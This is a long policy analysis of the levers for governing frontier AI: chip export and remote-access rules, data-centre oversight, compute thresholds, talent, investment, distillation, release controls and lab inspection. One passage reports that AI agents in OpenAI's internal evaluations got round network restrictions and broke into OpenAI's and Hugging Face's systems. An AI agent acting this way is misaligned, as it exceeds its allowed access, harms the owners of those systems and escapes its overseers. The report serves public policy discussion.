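The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to ship H200-class chips to China and began judging them case by case. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and they may not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

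The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 and H200 have a TPP of about 15,800, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are far above the limit.

Chinese labs could also rent chips in countries such as Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad, because it gives foundries fewer ways to show that a design isn't a restricted AI chip. And it formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips.

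| What a company wants to do | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ship H200-class chips to China | Needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Ship Blackwell-class chips to China | Needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's branch in another country | Needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Needs a licence, unless the buyer or its parent is American |
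| Supply an overseas data centre that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies | Needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case; existing providers have until 17 February 2027 |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for a large amount of compute at 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, which would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run of roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, they would need almost 13 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

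The cut-off is therefore far too low for frontier training but still allows training a model the size of V3. A Chinese lab could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Slow links between the sites would make the chips nearly useless for one large pre-training run, but the lab could still use them for small experiments or for serving customers.

Some restricted chips also get past the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If the estimate is right, far more chips have got through than the roughly 100,000 that an earlier estimate gave for 2024. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, a sign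 of the rule's cost to others.

### Congress and chip tracking

Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales by default, so the bill's main effect would be to stop a president from reversing the policy alone.

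The proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to check where exported chips are. They could use inspections, written assurances or signals from the chips. A chip's reply to a trusted server can prove that it is within a certain distance, because signals travel through optical fibre at no more than about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres, since the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler could still switch the chip off or block its replies, but the missing replies would be a warning sign.

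The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that it could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia loses sales if smuggling stops, so its private admission is more believable than the trade group's public doubts.

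### Data centres and their landlords

Export rules don't cover chips that stay in the United States, where the leading labs are, but a government can oversee those chips through the data centres that house them. The five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. The records of a few cloud providers would show where most of the rented frontier compute is.

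A data center landlord knows who the customer is, how many chips it has, how long it has had them and how much power they draw. That is probably enough to spot a very large training run, but it wouldn't reveal what the model can do. Such a run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy for weeks, whereas the load from serving users rises and falls with the time of day.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used this approach, requiring owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The cut-off was 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with fast links, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule brings back part of the idea at a far lower cut-off, but only for Chinese customers of overseas data centres.

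A rule that covers only cloud rentals would miss Google and Meta, which train mostly in their own data centres. It would also have to keep up with new providers such as SpaceX, whose deals with rival labs show how quickly a lab can find more chips. If one provider cut off a rich lab, another could supply it unless the same rule bound both. A rule covering every data centre above a certain size would avoid both problems.

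Cloud providers also have their own interests. Google supplies Anthropic with computing power, owns part of it and competes with it. Google could reasonably report how many chips Anthropic uses, but it shouldn't decide whether Anthropic is safe enough to have them.

Few governments could use computing power as a point of control. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that about 90% of frontier computing power is in the United States and China. Other countries have few large sites to inspect, so they depend on rules about the models sold in their markets.

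### Most AI compute isn't at frontier labs

The five best-equipped American labs used well under half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Rules for every AI chip would therefore mostly affect other users, such as online shops, video services and small developers. A size cut-off removes most of that burden, since few other users need tens of thousands of linked chips. The November rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

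The low share also makes it harder to slow the frontier by limiting the total supply of chips. Frontier labs can outbid most other users, so those users would run short first. The leading labs kept growing through the shortage of early 2026.

That may change within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double about every two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five years. A limit on chip production would then limit the frontier directly. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can continue without an economic transformation, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year.

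### Thresholds on training runs

The third place to act is the training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Developers of such models must publish their safety plans if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Biden's order also used 10^26 FLOP, but set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

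The EU and California thresholds determine which developers must meet extra requirements, but they don't limit how large a run may be. The advantage of a compute threshold is that a lab knows how large a run will be before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

A regulator can also check a declared training run against the chips and power it would need. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, 10^26 FLOP would take about 85 million chip-hours, or 39,000 H100-class chips running for 90 days. By Sastry and colleagues' power figure, those chips would draw about 50 megawatts. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period would need 3,900 chips and 5 megawatts, making it much less conspicuous.

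Training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities since reasoning models arrived. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1, but its estimated training compute was only about 40% of the European threshold. Sastry and colleagues had warned that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that an unforeseen improvement requiring little compute could drastically change a system's abilities.

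### How a threshold erodes

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for any given result. If efficiency triples each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take, after t years:

compute needed = 10^26 / 3^t

If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. It would take 10^25 after 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). A model that California's law covers today could therefore have an equally capable successor that the law doesn't cover, and soon afterwards one that falls below the European threshold too.

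Tripling is at the slow end of the estimates. The table shows how long a tenfold reduction takes at other rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10^26 result needs 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 60-fold (the estimate for labs catching up) | 7 months |

Training runs also become harder to detect as the computing power needed for a given result falls. If it falls threefold each year, a result that needs a 50-megawatt site today would need a site of about 5 megawatts in two years.

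Regulators could update the threshold regularly, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. The computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to cover only frontier models would have to rise 25-fold in two years, from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall ninefold, to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. The European Commission has some room to respond because it can change its threshold without a new law and designate models below it.

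Lower thresholds would extend the rules to smaller companies, which are least able to afford the paperwork. Sastry and colleagues report similar worries that licences for large-scale compute could reduce competition or let the companies that already have them shape the rules.

### Weapons that need little compute

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute controls are misdirected because the danger of an AI system doesn't rise in proportion to the compute behind it. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters on small computers about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A small model trained on Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, can recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. No compute threshold for language models would cover models this small.

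They also argue that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, which left the controls open to bargaining. The government restricted the H200 on security grounds, then allowed its sale in return for a share of the revenue. The November rule on remote access has since tightened policy again. Both changes came within about a year, which supports their point that the controls change with politics.

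This argument is strong against export controls, which American officials have justified partly by citing China's military modernisation. It is weaker against rules for frontier labs. Those rules mainly concern general models that might help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a long cyberattack, and the largest developers have usually been the first to build models with such abilities.

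Gupta and Reddie would judge systems by intent and demonstrated ability, using live tests that developers can't prepare for. These tests would measure danger more directly than FLOP, but they require access to a finished model, and testing an open-weight model after release is too late. Regulators could combine the two approaches by using a compute threshold to decide which developers must submit to testing before release. Small military systems would still need separate rules.

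### Buying time

Fogelson and colleagues extend their point about tests with a maximum score to dangerous abilities, and ask whether limits on compute can keep one out of reach permanently. Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C. A leader's effective compute multiplies by b each year, and a poorer developer's by a smaller factor a, because it gains from better methods and cheaper chips but not from a growing budget. If P has a maximum, then as the years t pass:

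P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0

The poorer developer therefore catches up on any ability with a ceiling, and controls only delay this. The leader's advantage can last on abilities without a ceiling.

Some dangerous abilities have a fixed threshold, while others can keep improving. A model reaches a threshold when it can reliably reproduce a known software vulnerability. The number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of the attack can keep increasing, and defenders with more compute than the attacker may keep an advantage.

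Results for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 show that the first kind of ability has partly spread. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests by the British and American government AI institutes in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser's code, K3 never gained full control, but the best closed models did on about 20. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would get less help from those models. Anyone can download K3 and run it without safeguards.

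How long a delay lasts depends on how fast the poorer developer improves. Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year because their training runs grow fivefold and their methods become three times as efficient. A developer on a fixed budget gets the same improvement in methods and, by Epoch AI's figure, about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold. If both start at the same level, the poorer developer takes about twice as long (ln 15 / ln 3.9) to reach any given ability. It would match the leaders' first-year abilities after two years and their third-year abilities after six. Distillation would shorten these times, and methods that the leaders keep secret would lengthen them.

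Limits on compute only postpone harm unless people use the delay to prepare. Software companies could fix the flaws that a leading model finds before cheaper models can find them too, and health agencies could prepare for new biological risks. The limits also become harder to apply over time, because a government that can supervise five or ten large developers today would eventually have to supervise hundreds of small ones.

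## People, money, model outputs and release as points of control

Besides chips, a government can try to control the researchers who train frontier models, the money that pays for them, the answers the models give and when labs release them. People and money do much worse than computing power on the five tests for a chokepoint. Release does better on some of them, and the US government acted most forcefully there in 2026.

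### Researchers

Every frontier lab needs people who have trained large models before, and only a few hundred people have worked on the biggest runs. Their expertise is harder to control than chips because border officials can't see what a researcher remembers about which experiments failed. Nobody can take that knowledge back when the researcher changes jobs, and several people in different labs usually share it.

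Visas control which foreign researchers can work at American labs. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new petitions for the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers. A lab that pays its researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year can afford the fee, and the best-known researchers can often get a different visa for people of extraordinary ability. The fee is harder for universities and small start-ups to afford.

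A stricter policy aimed at Chinese researchers would mostly hurt the United States. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Turning Chinese researchers away would send some of them to Chinese labs. It also wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek, which recruited in China.

Employers can slow the movement of know-how with contracts. A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from joining a rival for a set time, and a long notice period has a similar effect. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. Britain allows non-competes if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025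 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing British staff not to work for a competitor for up to a year.

Such delays could work better in AI than in most industries because the knowledge goes out of date quickly. At 14 ECI points of progress a year, a researcher who waits 12 months arrives with methods that are 14 points out of date. The delays would also cost the lab little. Paying 100 leavers $350,000 each for a year would cost $35 million, or about 0.3% of OpenAI's 2025 R&D spending excluding compute.

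New companies would bear most of the harm. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a compulsory year's wait would have delayed a lab that now shares first place. The effect on how often staff change jobs might also be modest. Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming treated the change as a natural experiment in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), and found that Michigan inventors changed jobs about 8% less often afterwards, relative to inventors in other states that did not enforce the clauses. A drop of that size would slow the spread of a training method only slightly, since one departing employee can be enough to spread it.

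China restricts travel more directly. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported a few weeks later that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. In March 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, China stopped two founders of the AI agent company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Such orders can keep particular people at home, but they do little to contain knowledge at a lab like DeepSeek, which publishes its methods, and they give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return.

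US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. If the government applied this to training methods, labs would need licences for many of their own staff. Congress could go further and classify AI research, as it did with nuclear weapons design. But research papers are speech under the First Amendment, and American courts rarely let the government block speech before it is published.

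### Investors and mergers

Governments have limited control over labs' money because it comes from many sources. A lab that loses one investor can find another, and Anthropic now pays for its compute mostly from sales. Money looks easier to control than people because governments can see large investments and have long experience of blocking mergers.

Merger law can apply to licence-and-hire deals, which once seemed to escape it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had acquired a team together with its know-how. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The authority also looked at Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and found that none qualified for a full merger investigation. In the United States, FTC staff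 studied the same partnerships and warned in January 2025 that they could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud provider.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) concludes that competition enforcement is necessary but not sufficient. Models that appear to compete may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. For example, Anthropic's computing contract with Google gives Google a strong hold on a rival without a merger.

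Merger review is also not designed to control frontier AI. A competition authority asks whether a deal would raise prices or remove a rival, and a careless lab can easily pass that test. If the authority succeeds in keeping more labs independent, regulators have more labs to supervise. If it blocks a deal for a start-up that has run out of money, as Adept nearly had, the start-up may close.

Limits on foreign investment have a narrower aim. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and has required them to report investments in companies that train one with more than 10^23. The rule also bans some investments below 10^25 FLOP, such as those in AI for military use. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025.

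The US rule on outbound investment has little effect on a lab with domestic money, such as DeepSeek. R1's training took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so on compute alone an American investor could have bought a stake in DeepSeek but would have had to report it. DeepSeek didn't need American investors because its parent hedge fund paid. The rule also exempts publicly traded shares, and MiniMax and Zhipu both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

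### Rules for companies above a certain size

Money may be more useful for deciding which companies should have extra duties. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), which proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier models instead of each model.

A lab's risks depend on its training runs, but also on how it protects its models from theft, what it does with unreleased models and how it runs its research. A company-wide rule covers all of these. It also avoids a problem with limits on training compute, which is that a lab can now make large gains after pre-training without a much bigger run. Universities and small developers would stay outside the rules, even if one of them trained an unusually large model.

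How a law measures a lab's size greatly affects which labs it covers. California's law imposes its heaviest duties on frontier developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025 to $4.5 billion, so it must have been roughly $375 million in 2024. If the law had existed then, Anthropic would have avoided those duties until the start of 2026, almost two years after its models matched GPT-4. A start-up like SSI, which has raised $7 billion and sells nothing, would avoid them indefinitely.

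Spending is an earlier signal. If the threshold were $1 billion a year on AI research, including compute, Anthropic would probably have crossed it in 2024. Reflection would probably have crossed it in 2026, since its chip rental alone costs $1.8 billion a year, but its first model scored only about half as high as the leading models. DeepSeek probably wouldn't have crossed it when it released R1, which nearly matched o1.

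For American labs, then, a spending rule errs mostly by including companies that aren't yet dangerous, which is a fairly minor problem if the rule requires only reports and audits. The bigger objection is that a company below the spending threshold can build a capable model cheaply, and more will as methods improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach needs a separate rule for those models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It set requirements that grew with the size of the developer, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

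### Model outputs

Labs have some power over rivals that train on their models' answers, because they control access to those answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. OpenAI asks some business users for identity documents before they can use its strongest models. It has also hidden o1's full reasoning since the model's release, showing users only a summary.

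These checks have to find a copier among millions of ordinary customers. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach. The price is not much of a deterrent either. A rough estimate is that MiniMax collected 130 billion tokens, which would have cost about $2 million at $15 per million tokens.

The law gives labs limited help. A contract binds only the customer who signed it, and an American company would struggle to enforce one against a shell company abroad. The US Copyright Office holds that text written entirely by a machine has no copyright, so a lab can't easily sue someone who got the outputs second-hand. A bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026 would have the government identify foreign companies that copy American models this way and allow it to sanction them. The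 NSA, CISA and FBI have since publicly named several companies.

Stricter customer checks would burden honest users, especially outside the United States. Critics point out that the labs trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and want a protection they did not give those writers. Companies can also legally learn from open-weight models, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

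Completely blocking distillation would make Chinese labs lag further behind but would not slow the leaders. On some measures, Chinese labs have recently trailed by less than their compute would predict. If distillation explained the whole difference, stopping it would add three to six months to the lag. Rented and smuggled chips probably explain part of the difference, so the added lag would be smaller.

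### The June 2026 order and the Anthropic withdrawal

A lab has to release a model to earn money from it, and a government can easily see the release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 made modest use of this point of control, at least on paper. It set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and a voluntary framework under which the government would see powerful models up to 30 days before release.

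The order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order still lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, because it calls for a government benchmark for determining when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any right to compensation.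 The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

The apparent reason was the risk of hacking. Anthropic had reported that a preview of Mythos autonomously found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then got similar attention. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners and told officials who was taking part. The administration approved a wide launch 12 days later.

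Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) and makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). No single step amounts to a licence, but after the Anthropic order every lab knew what could happen if it refused a request. OpenAI's agreement was only formally voluntary. The administration finished its framework in August and has refused to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or what a model must do to pass.

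That is a fair description of how the system works, although "licensing" suggests more order than there is, since a licence has published conditions and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of a licensing regime because the government acted after release and without a consistent standard. The author also suspects that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department over military uses of Claude. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president with secret rules could favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a new model before an election.

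The legal basis is also weak. An analysis of the June order in Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need an existing law or a new one, and that courts would quickly stop it without one. Export law is an awkward substitute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and that BIS has said potential access to something doesn't count as releasing it. BIS could more naturally have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but it gave up the category for model weights in May 2025, along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

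### What control over release misses

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to write code and run research, and could keep doing so if they were banned from releasing them to the public. A ban could therefore have almost no effect on a lab's progress for months, though it would eventually slow the lab, which needs revenue to pay for compute. The delays so far, of 12 and 19 days, are far shorter than the two or three months by which halving a lab's compute would set it back.

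Open-weight models are harder to regulate because, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of them once they publish the weights. A government would have to act before publication, and the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies that don't answer to the U.S. government. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow legal route to regulating even American models. Courts haven't settled whether model weights are speech, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

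### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would replace this improvised system with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
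|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | government evaluators based inside the companies | binding safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions and possible limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | independent organisations | a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards |

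The SAFE AI Act would apply at the earliest stage before release. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which would close the gap left by the June measures. The regulator could also limit the inputs a company uses to develop models or how fast its capabilities grow. Hashim et al. interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after the law passed, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise 21 points in those 18 months, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and the best models of autumn 2026. The delayed measures would therefore first apply to models that nobody has tested yet.

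Any such law also depends on how many models the government can test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about an OpenAI plan that would require developers to submit models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would be no obstacle. If a law instead required developers to wait for the tests to finish, understaffing would delay every release.

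The SAFE AI Act is the only bill with support from both parties, and Celeste Maloy is its only Republican supporter. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but Democrats will control both chambers from January. The White House may still resist regulation, since President Trump has dismissed calls for it.

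### Inspecting how labs work

Nobody can confiscate a lab's research culture, but an outsider who works inside the lab can see how it makes decisions, whether managers overrule safety staff, and how many chips the safety teams get.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) then signed an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines they agreed to in December. By the end of that month, each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor safety. By the end of January it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges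 are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

The access is real progress, but evaluators can't do much with what they find. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that at most labs an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish but can't stop anything. They want every lab to name the person who can halt a project and to say whether anyone has used or tested that power. They also want each lab to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. A lab could do all of this alone and without slowing down. They note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks, before the law made it binding.

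An incident at OpenAI illustrates both the value of inspection and its limits. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal evaluations got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but, despite their skill and full access, understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

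In November, Amodei (2026) asked for laws that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei doesn't want a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because a leading lab has the staff and money to deal with regulators and a newcomer may not. Anthropic's lobbying hasn't eased that suspicion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found that a draft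 the company circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release.

The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. A licence that requires newcomers to copy the leaders' safety methods would protect the leaders. A waiting period mostly hurts the lab with the strongest model. The frontier advances about 3.5 points in ninety days, and Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the end of November, so either could lose first place if it waited and the other did not. Inspections cost little compared with computing bills in the billions, and a spending threshold can exempt small companies.

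Who pays the auditor matters more, and under the White House accord each company hires its own. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June, also called for independent evaluators. The Decoder reports that these evaluators could not have financial ties to the lab, and that a system of ratings and assignments would stop labs from picking the most lenient one. This is a better design than the accord's.

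An inspector who sees the training methods of several labs could also carry ideas between them, deliberately or not, and speed up the rivals that inspection is meant to slow down. Regulators could assign each inspector to a single lab, but few people are qualified, and many of them used to work for the labs.

### The levers side by side

The table applies the same five questions to each lever, including the three that act on computing power.

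| Lever | Can a lab avoid it? | Can a government see what it needs to? | Can anyone withhold or stop it? | How many companies or people hold it? | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Partly, by smuggling or renting | Mostly | Yes | Very few suppliers | High, since many industries use the same chips |
| Data centres | Hardly, if the rule covers every large site | Yes, if owners report | Yes | Five companies own about 71% of AI compute | Low with a high size limit |
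| Limits on training compute | Increasingly, as methods improve | Only with reports from labs | Yes, before the run | A few developers | Low, but it rises if the limit falls |
| Researchers | Yes, by training new ones | Job moves, but not knowledge | Only for a time | A few hundred people | High for researchers and start-ups |
| Investment and mergers | Yes, with other investors or sales | Yes | Single deals only | Many investors | Moderate |
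| Duties based on company size | Only by staying small | Yes, from accounts | No, but fines are possible | Perhaps a dozen companies | Low |
| Model outputs | Leaders don't need them; followers lose months | Poorly | Partly | A few labs | Moderate, for honest customers |
| Release | For a time, by using the model internally | Yes | Yes, but not after a lab publishes the weights | A few labs | High, since all customers can lose access |
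| Inspection inside labs | Yes, until a law requires it | Yes, better than by any other means | Only if inspectors have the power to stop work | A few labs and few qualified inspectors | Low, apart from leaks |
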